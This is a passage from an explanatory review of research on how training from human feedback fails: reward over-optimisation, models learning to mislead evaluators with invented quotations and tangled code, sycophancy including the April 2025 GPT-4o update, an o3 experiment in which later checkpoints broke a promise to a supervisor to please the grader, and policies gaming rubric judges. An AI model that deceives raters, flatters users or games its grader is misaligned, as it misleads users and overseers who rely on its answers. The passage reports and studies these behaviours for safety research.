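Unlike the reward model in the derivation, real reward models don't reproduce the raters' choices perfectly. This can lead to reward over-optimisation, where training keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of this effect, made using models from the GPT-3 generation.

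Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model against each one. At every stage they could check the results against the gold model's scores.

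They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases, the small reward model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Write $D$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score $R$ followed these curves closely:

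$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = D\,(a - bD), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = D\,(a - b \log D)$$

The constant $a$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ how quickly the reward model's flaws reduce that improvement. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at $D = a/2b$, and at twice that distance no gain remains. Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

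Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size did little better than chance. The KL penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting point. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but never found an explicit law for its effect.

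The gold model in these experiments was right by definition, so over-optimisation appeared even though no errors were missed. It is an additional problem, and more data eases it but does not correct for errors that most raters miss. If most raters overlook the daily dose of methotrexate, another 50,000 comparisons from the same people will make the reward model better at predicting their approval, and it will still score the answer with the daily dose higher.

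Gao and colleagues also show why random noise can't explain the fall in true quality. If the small reward model's score were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, pushing it higher would still raise true quality, only more slowly than the score. Since quality fell, either the noise wasn't independent and well-behaved, or the reward model was systematically wrong in a way the policy could exploit. Random rater errors differ from shared ones in much the same way.

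### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested with real people whether training for approval makes a model better at its task or only better at winning approval. The study used a reading task and a programming task, both with known answers. In the reading task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every official test for the problem, 34 on average.

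The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned them on examples and then trained them with PPO, using three sources of reward:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, which those people had made without a time limit.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from about 39,000 votes on Chatbot Arena.
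- For programming, there were too few human judgements to train on, so the researchers imitated them. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A program therefore earned the reward if it passed the two easiest official tests. This rule matched an evaluator's verdicts almost as well as a second evaluator did, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63.

Thirty-five people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Each group judged both models' answers to 250 questions.

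| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. Wen and colleagues measured false approval only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and the evaluators accepted the wrong answers written after RLHF far more often than the earlier ones. They tried at least as hard on the later answers. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators got worse, so the rise wasn't due to a few gullible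 people.

The evaluators' written reasons help explain how this happened. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments often revealed its errors by starting in support of one answer and ending in support of the other. Afterwards, they consistently supported the wrong answer and included invented quotations and statistics. The programs became more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The version from before RLHF had passed 58% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. Training had replaced the kinds of mistakes evaluators look for with kinds they don't. Hosking and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's answers more assertive.

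The detection rate can change during training, but the derivation above treats it as fixed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators declined to approve 59% of wrong answers before RLHF and 35% after it. A developer who measured detection on the old model's answers would have overestimated the rate for the new model's answers.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. This time correctness improved. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false approval rate rose much less than in the main experiment. The reading model's arguments for its answers were mostly unconvincing, because it hadn't been rewarded for arguing well, and evaluators often said they were unsure. So the extra false approvals in the main experiment came largely from what the reward measured and weren't an inevitable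 result of further training.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about expert-level errors. The evaluators judged single answers instead of choosing between two, and none of the questions concerned medicine or law. The evaluators also mostly lacked time, not expertise. For the reading questions, a patient reader could have found everything they needed in the passage in half an hour. A lay rater could not work out how often to take methotrexate just by reading the text more carefully.

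#### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found problems that its paper hadn't mentioned. The code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, between 86% and 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so they could only score arguments on whether they sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. In the programming tasks, the cut-off removed part of the problem description in about a third of cases.

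They then fixed the reading experiment that used the general reward. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. The reward still came from human preferences, but now accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the missing text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the older model or its way of answering also contributed to the original result.

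Wen's team defends the design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that companies without the largest budgets may well do the same. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

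Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three rewards and did not repeat the human study, so they have no new false approval rates. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They question how strongly that incentive acts in an ordinary project, and on that point their criticism is convincing. When a policy can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise it, training can only make the policy more persuasive.

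A lay rater who has never heard of methotrexate is in the same position as a reward model without the passage. But the language model usually isn't in the policy's position, because it has probably read about weekly doses many times during pretraining. For medical advice, the result probably lies somewhere between those of the two experiments, but neither experiment shows where.

### Agreeing with the user

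Sycophancy fits the derivation well, because agreement can help make a wrong answer attractive. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five changed their answers to suit the user. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

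To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early preference data using 23 features, such as how assertive or empathetic each answer was. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Its effect was modest, since no single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to favor truthful answers.

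In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They compared two kinds of reply, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. The reward model for Claude 2 usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable falsehood higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the falsehood scored higher 95% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the truthful reply, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

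To make the agreeable replies very persuasive, the researchers instructed a model to write them and picked the most highly rated of 4,096 attempts. The experiment shows how raters might cope with a very persuasive model, but not how often they met such replies in 2023. The crowdworkers weren't the ones who held the misconception, so flattery can't explain their votes. They were choosing between two confident explanations of something they didn't know, much like a lay rater comparing two medical answers.

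Sharma and colleagues collected five votes per pair and suggest pooling more people's preferences as one possible remedy. That should work where most people prefer the truthful response, as the crowdworkers did overall, but it would make the data worse on any misconception where most people prefer the false one.

During reinforcement learning against a reward model, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But using the same reward model to choose the best of several answers reduced some forms of sycophancy. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so rater preferences can't be the only cause.

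Shapira and colleagues help explain the mixed results. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion, generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others, so an average over all prompts would hide both effects.

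#### How strong is the preference for agreement?

It is often right to agree with a user, for example when the user says that methotrexate is a weekly drug. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore took into account whether the user's claim was valid. They used an AI judge to score how far the answers in three sets of human preference data validated the user.

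| | Anthropic's early data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer validated the user more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer validated the user less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

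In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally validating. The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreeing was appropriate. The researchers conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. But the datasets differ a great deal. Where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured the more validating answer. Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, showed a slight preference the other way, which suggests that the choice of raters and instructions matters.

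Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong. If so, the model could reward a mistake even if raters judged every pair they saw correctly.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how this went wrong in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

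Adding a new signal can unintentionally make training reward flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward scores a frank answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while user clicks score the flattering answer 0.8 higher. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and the clicks 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.24. At equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.15. OpenAI does not give the real weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

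OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as the training signal. In a small trial, users liked the new model, as expected of a model trained partly on what users like. It also did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who specialized in how models behave, said the model felt slightly off. The company trusted the figures over these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers were not doctors or lawyers, and nobody had asked them to look for clinical errors, but a few experienced people had noticed something that the larger number of ratings did not reveal.

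Paid raters may not have the same effect as users. Chandna and colleagues stress the difference between feedback from the two groups. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a false belief will tend to favour the answer that agrees with it. An independent rater might not hold that belief. Using independent raters gives only limited protection against expert-level errors, though, because a rater can overlook a wrong dose without having believed in it beforehand.

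### Models that learn what the grader wants

The training described so far makes high-scoring answers more likely without requiring the model to represent its raters. A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and adjust its answers to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves identically to one that aims for what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

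The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two with an experiment. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

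| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what the documents said about the grader. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences on programming style more closely and sided less with users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. A separate model that researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

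These versions of o3 were trained for capability without any safety training, and the graders in that run were not lay people choosing between medical answers, so the results don't show that ChatGPT tailors clinical advice to the errors raters miss. They are relevant, though, to what could happen if a reward-seeking model were trained on human ratings. In the derivation, raters favor the daily dose of methotrexate only if it happens to appear in a well-written answer. A model that had learned what raters check could instead optimize for those things and neglect the rest. Better detection by raters might not fix this, because the model could learn the new limits of what they check.

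### Why accuracy can improve anyway

Human feedback has made models more accurate on several measures, as with InstructGPT's gains over GPT-3. In the repaired reading experiment by Chandna and colleagues, a reward learned from ordinary human preferences raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues found that preference data rewarded truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models scored the correction above the error on most of the prompts tested.

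All of this is consistent with the derivation, which predicts that training removes a mistake whenever enough raters notice it. The two effects can occur in the same model. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions and gets half of them wrong. The possible mistake is obvious on 80 of the questions, where 70% of raters notice it, and is an expert-level error on the other 20, where 10% notice it. The raters otherwise behave as before, with $s$ at 0.7, and β is 0.5.

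| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a plain mistake | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong answers with an expert-level error | 10 | 15 |
| All wrong answers | 50 | 20 |
| Share of wrong answers that a rater notices | 58% | 26% |

The model has become much more accurate, and its remaining mistakes are much harder to find. The raters' detection rate has fallen by more than half, although they are no less careful. This can happen without the model having any information about its raters. It may also explain part of the rise in false approval that Wen and colleagues measured.

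A developer who tested the trained model with the same raters would see reported mistakes fall by more than 80%, from 29 to 5. But the true number of mistakes fell by 60%, and the number of expert-level errors rose by half.

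## Can experts put their knowledge into the reward by writing criteria?

Raters can penalize a mistake only if they notice it while reading. Experts could instead write down in advance what a good answer to a prompt must contain and what it must avoid. This list of criteria, usually with points attached, is called a rubric. A language model, called an AI judge, checks each of the trained model's answers against every criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

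### From criteria to a reward

For the two methotrexate answers, the friendly A with its daily dose and the clumsier B with the correct weekly one, a rheumatologist might write a rubric like this, in which the points and verdicts are invented:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take methotrexate once a week | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Recommends taking it every day | −10 | −10 | 0 |
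| Tells the patient to report a fever or mouth ulcers | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Mentions regular blood tests | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Is easy to follow | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 15 |

The standard formula, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives it, divides the points earned by the positive points available:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points for a criterion, and $s_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion applies and 0 if not. A result below 0 is set to 0, and a result above 1 is set to 1. Answer A scores 5/25, or 0.20, and B scores 15/25, or 0.60. The reward favours B even if no lay rater would have noticed the daily dose.

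Without the penalty, the two answers would tie at 0.60, because A makes up for the missing weekly dose by meeting three easier criteria. With both dose criteria removed, A would score 1.00 and B 0.33.

A rubric also makes omissions easier to catch. A doctor reading an answer without one has to remember that the answer should mention blood tests, whereas a judge given that criterion only has to check whether it does.

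Training then proceeds much as it does with a reward model. Several of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method related to PPO that scores a group of answers to the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. Developers can also combine rubrics with rewards that a program can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project in which combining the two worked better than using either alone.

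### Rubrics by physicians and lawyers

The best-known medical rubrics are those in HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) count 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, or nearly ten per conversation.

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and compared its verdicts with physicians'. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a macro F1 of 0.71, which averages how well the judge identifies met and unmet criteria, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. That is a reasonable standard for a judge, but it doesn't show who was right when GPT-4.1 and a physician disagreed.

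PRBench applies the same approach to law and finance. Its 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, 500 of them legal, with 10 to 30 criteria each. Everyone who worked on the legal tasks had a law degree. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the lowest scores are for errors that make an answer invalid or harmful. An expert could, for example, deduct points for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. The writers were also encouraged to hint at the jurisdiction in the question, which makes the right answer easier to identify.

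Independent experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. The reviewers judged one criterion at a time, so their agreement suggests that the listed criteria are sound, but not that the lists are complete. On 101 tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts' grading about as well as two experts agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.59. PRBench tests finished models, and Akyürek and colleagues did not use its rubrics for training.

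A rubric is limited by its author's knowledge. Auriel, in *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job*, complains that engineers and data contractors often search the web for an afternoon and then write the criteria themselves. Their rubric for a contract might check that it has the expected sections, while a senior partner would check whether the governing law suits the jurisdiction and whether a court there would enforce the non-compete clause. This is one practitioner's opinion, but a policy trained on the engineer's rubric would earn no reward for getting the governing law right.

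### What training on rubrics has gained

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o, rather than physicians, wrote the rubrics from reference answers, which stood in for expert knowledge. The smaller GPT-4o-mini judged the model's responses.

One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has separate criteria for applying the formula, recommending the safe dose and explaining why the first dose is only partial.

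On HealthBench, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on the judge's overall mark from 1 to 10. In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians' rubrics were available, and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
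| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by physicians did about as well as rubrics a model wrote from reference answers. Someone still has to supply those answers, so experts may still be needed, but to write reference answers instead of rubrics.

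The experiment doesn't show how much better rubrics work than ordinary RLHF, because Gunjal and colleagues did not train any model against a reward model learned from preferences. The comparison also favours rubric training because HealthBench scores answers by rubric. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit its judge would have kept that advantage on the test. However, rubric training also improved results on a multiple-choice science test by up to a relative 7%, and that test is much harder to exploit in this way because its correct answers are known.

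#### A comparison with preferences

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, compared rubrics with whole-answer preferences more directly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafted the rubrics, physicians corrected them in batches of 500, and the corrected examples guided the next batch. Eventually 96.4% of the rubrics passed the physicians' check. One draft criterion ruled out an answer that disclosed it came from an AI, because the user had written "If you are a doctor, please answer". The physicians changed the criterion to ask for a professional tone and to treat the disclosure as a safety feature.

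The rubrics have three parts: basic proficiency ($S_1$, from 0 to 1), bonus points for qualities such as empathy ($S_2$), and a count of safety violations ($S_3$). The reward is

$$r = \mathrm{clip}(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\; 0,\; 1+\beta) - \lambda S_3, \qquad \lambda \ge 1 + \beta$$

In this formula, β is the room left for bonus points, not the strength of the KL penalty. Because λ is at least as large as the highest possible positive score, an answer with one violation cannot score above zero. If recommending daily methotrexate counted as a violation, an answer that recommended it could not score above zero, however friendly or complete it was.

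Geng and colleagues used their rubrics to relabel UltraMedical, an existing set of medical preference comparisons. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 80.5 on the associated benchmark. One trained on the new labels scored 81.9, and one trained on a separate comparison for each criterion scored 83.6. A model trained on labels from rubrics like those of Gunjal and colleagues scored 79.0, slightly below the original, so whether rubrics improved on plain preferences depended on their quality.

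Language models trained with the new rubrics also outscored models trained on the original comparisons, both on HealthBench and on the ProMedical benchmark, but these benchmarks also use rubrics. Keeping safety separate had a clearer effect. When Geng and colleagues combined the criteria into one score, safety on their benchmark was 81.5%, compared with 90.3% when they kept them separate. They report different safety figures for the same reward model in different places, so small differences in their results deserve little weight.

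One of their cases shows what a safety criterion can catch. A man asked about a prenatal screening report after his wife had lost an earlier pregnancy to a rare structural defect. One chatbot answer reassured him warmly and falsely claimed "15+ years" of experience reviewing such reports. A rater might well have preferred this answer for its confidence. The other answer explained that the test looks for chromosomal problems and could not rule out the same defect.

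### Mistakes that the author did not foresee

An expert can list the main points of a good answer, but not every possible mistake. Under the invented methotrexate rubric, an answer would lose no points if it gave the weekly dose and then told the patient to take a double dose after missing one.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of this problem in medicine and science. They trained small models on rubric scores and had stronger AI judges compare each trained model with the original. Judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while those that rated the answers without rubrics preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant.

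A likely explanation is that longer answers meet more criteria but also make more claims, some of them false. The rubrics didn't penalize false claims because all the criteria in these datasets carried positive points. The finding needs confirmation because the judges were language models rather than physicians, but it suggests that rubrics reduce omissions better than they prevent new false statements.

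When Gunjal and colleagues removed the penalties from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a model writes poor penalties because predicting which mistakes matter takes human expertise. Neither study isolated the effect of penalties written by physicians. A catch-all criterion such as "contains no false medical statement" would cover unforeseen mistakes, but the judge would then need the medical knowledge that the rubric was supposed to supply.

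Rubrics can also change during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises the criteria in response to the policy's errors while keeping their original intent. This could help, but only with mistakes that someone or something detects.

#### When experts disagree

Experts also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. HealthBench's physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that disagreement was highest, at 30%, on whether an answer had sought enough context, and was 26% on emergency referrals. These are the areas where a missing question or warning can do the most harm. More precise wording may help only a little, since the wording features and answer length they tested explained about 1% of the disagreement.

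A rubric at least shows what the experts disagree about, which a split vote between two answers doesn't. If one physician wants an answer to include a question about kidney disease and another doesn't, the developer can discuss that criterion with both.

### Answers that satisfy only the wording

The judge also makes mistakes, which training can exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts on medical answers with the majority verdict of three leading models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its verdicts, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8%.

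Those rates come from answers written before training. During training, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met since the previous check were rejected by all three leading models. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so some of their measured improvement may reflect its errors.

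Stronger and weaker judges made similar errors. They gave credit for a two-part criterion when an answer met only one part, treated an implied claim as if it were stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. If a criterion required an answer to give the weekly dose and warn against daily use, a judge might award the points for the dose alone. The PRBench instructions reduce this risk by limiting each criterion to one requirement.

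Even a perfect judge would not stop a policy from collecting easy points. In the bicarbonate example, an answer could apply the formula, use the patient's data correctly and then recommend giving the full 780 milliequivalents at once. With the fixed weights that Gunjal and colleagues tested, it would still earn about a third of the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* discusses grouping criteria so that an answer earns nothing for a group unless it meets every criterion in it. If the safe dose and the formula were in the same group, this answer would get no points for the calculation.

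*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly hides some of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such methods leave a faulty rubric unchanged, and proposes repairing it before training. The two approaches address different problems, because hiding criteria can't supply a missing one.

### The cost of expert judgement

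Experts need a lot of time to judge answers this carefully. A physician working for Geng and colleagues took about 30 minutes to check two answers against a rubric and received $4, or about $8 an hour. Mercor's contractors reportedly average $110 an hour, and at that rate the same comparison would cost $55.

The ProMedical training set has about 52,000 prompts. One physician comparison for each would take 26,000 hours, or 65 weeks if the project's ten physicians worked full time. At $110 an hour, this would cost about $2.9 million. A large developer could afford that, but the wait would be harder to accept while models change every few months. Physicians therefore judged every item only in the 795-item test set, and GPT-4.1 labelled the training data.

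A rubric uses expert time more efficiently because a judge can apply it to any number of answers. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment with expert-curated criteria for following instructions, in which the AI judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps, or roughly 12,800 answers based on the batch sizes given. The same amount would have paid ProMedical's physicians for three comparisons. The $12 doesn't include the experts' work on the criteria. More training also didn't always help, since the average training score fell after the third of five passes through the data.

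### Sending only some items to experts

Developers could also save expert time by letting lay raters or a model handle most comparisons and sending only the difficult ones to experts. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) gave an early formal account of how to choose whom to ask. In its model, a teacher's reliability $b$ depends on the question, and the teacher chooses the better of two items with probability $\sigma(b \times \text{gap})$, where the gap is the true difference in quality. If the gap is 1, a teacher with reliability 3 chooses correctly 95% of the time, and one with reliability 0 guesses at random.

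The researchers tested this with four simulated teachers on two control tasks. Asking the most reliable teacher for each comparison, instead of one at random, raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole on a cart, and from 259 to 890 for making a simulated figure walk. The pole results varied widely between runs. The program had access to each teacher's reliability, which the researchers acknowledge would not be possible with real people.

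Lay raters' errors are also less random in practice than in this model, because those who don't notice the daily dose of methotrexate tend to agree on the better-written answer.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, select comparisons without knowing anything about the raters. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same answers.
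3. The program ranks the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Where agreement is weak, or the reward model prefers the other answer, the label is suspect.
4. People relabel part of the suspect group, while the program simply reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, which count several times over, and on the labels that looked safest. The cycle then repeats.

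On Anthropic's early preference data, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated a language model trained on the resulting labels for the Anthropic data slightly better than one trained on the full set of human labels. But "accuracy" here means agreement with the labels already in the datasets, which did not come from domain experts. On the Anthropic data, the method learned to reproduce the choices of raters who rarely checked facts.

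#### How would the system know?

Xu and colleagues' method looks for conflict between a label and the reward model, but an expert-level error may not cause any. If GPT-4o prefers the fluent answer with the daily dose, and the reward model has learned to prefer fluent answers, the two will agree strongly and the comparison will look easy. People check fewer than 0.1% of the comparisons in that group. Lay raters' confidence can miss these errors too, because people who don't know that a question is difficult have no reason to report doubt.

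Surface features don't seem to help much either. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases physicians would disagree about, using features such as length and wording. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from these features scored 0.58, and a method based on the meaning of the whole text scored 0.485. The result suggests that a difficult medical case may look much like an easy one, although disagreement between physicians is not the same as an error that lay raters miss.

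A developer could instead use subject and possible harm to choose which answers experts review, for example by sending them every answer that mentions a drug dose or a legal deadline. This doesn't require anyone to notice a mistake first, but it would send experts many sound answers and miss dangerous advice on topics the developer hadn't listed.

Random checks can cover those topics. If 2% of the comparisons that looked easy contain a missed error, experts who recognise every error they see have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 150. If they recognised only a fifth of the errors, about the rate for individual annotators in Cecil and Freedman's study of long medical answers, the developer would need a sample of about 750 for the same chance.

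## Can AI assistance help raters find mistakes beyond their own knowledge?

AI assistance has helped people find mistakes they would otherwise have missed, but mostly mistakes they could confirm themselves once the AI had pointed them out. Whether it works for expert-level errors in medicine and law is much less certain.

Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising a system whose answers the supervisor could not have produced or checked alone. A lay rater choosing between two answers about methotrexate already has this problem, because the model was probably trained on far more text about the drug than the rater has read. The usual worry, however, is about future models that outperform people at most tasks.

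More time and a search engine don't always make up for a rater's lack of expertise. In 2023, Rein and colleagues tested this with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Skilled people from outside each question's field did far worse than experts, even though they could search the web. The questions were meant to resist searching (the G and P stand for "Google-proof"), so the result doesn't apply to a drug dose that anyone can look up. But it does show that some expert-level errors would probably survive a careful search.

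### Scoring helped non-experts against experts

To test an oversight method, researchers need to know which answers are right, but the method is meant for cases where nobody involved knows. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. The researcher chooses a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then use the model to do the task as well as they can, without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts score the results once the non-experts are satisfied with them. For example, Cotra asked whether people with no clinical training could get reliably sound medical advice from GPT-3 without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

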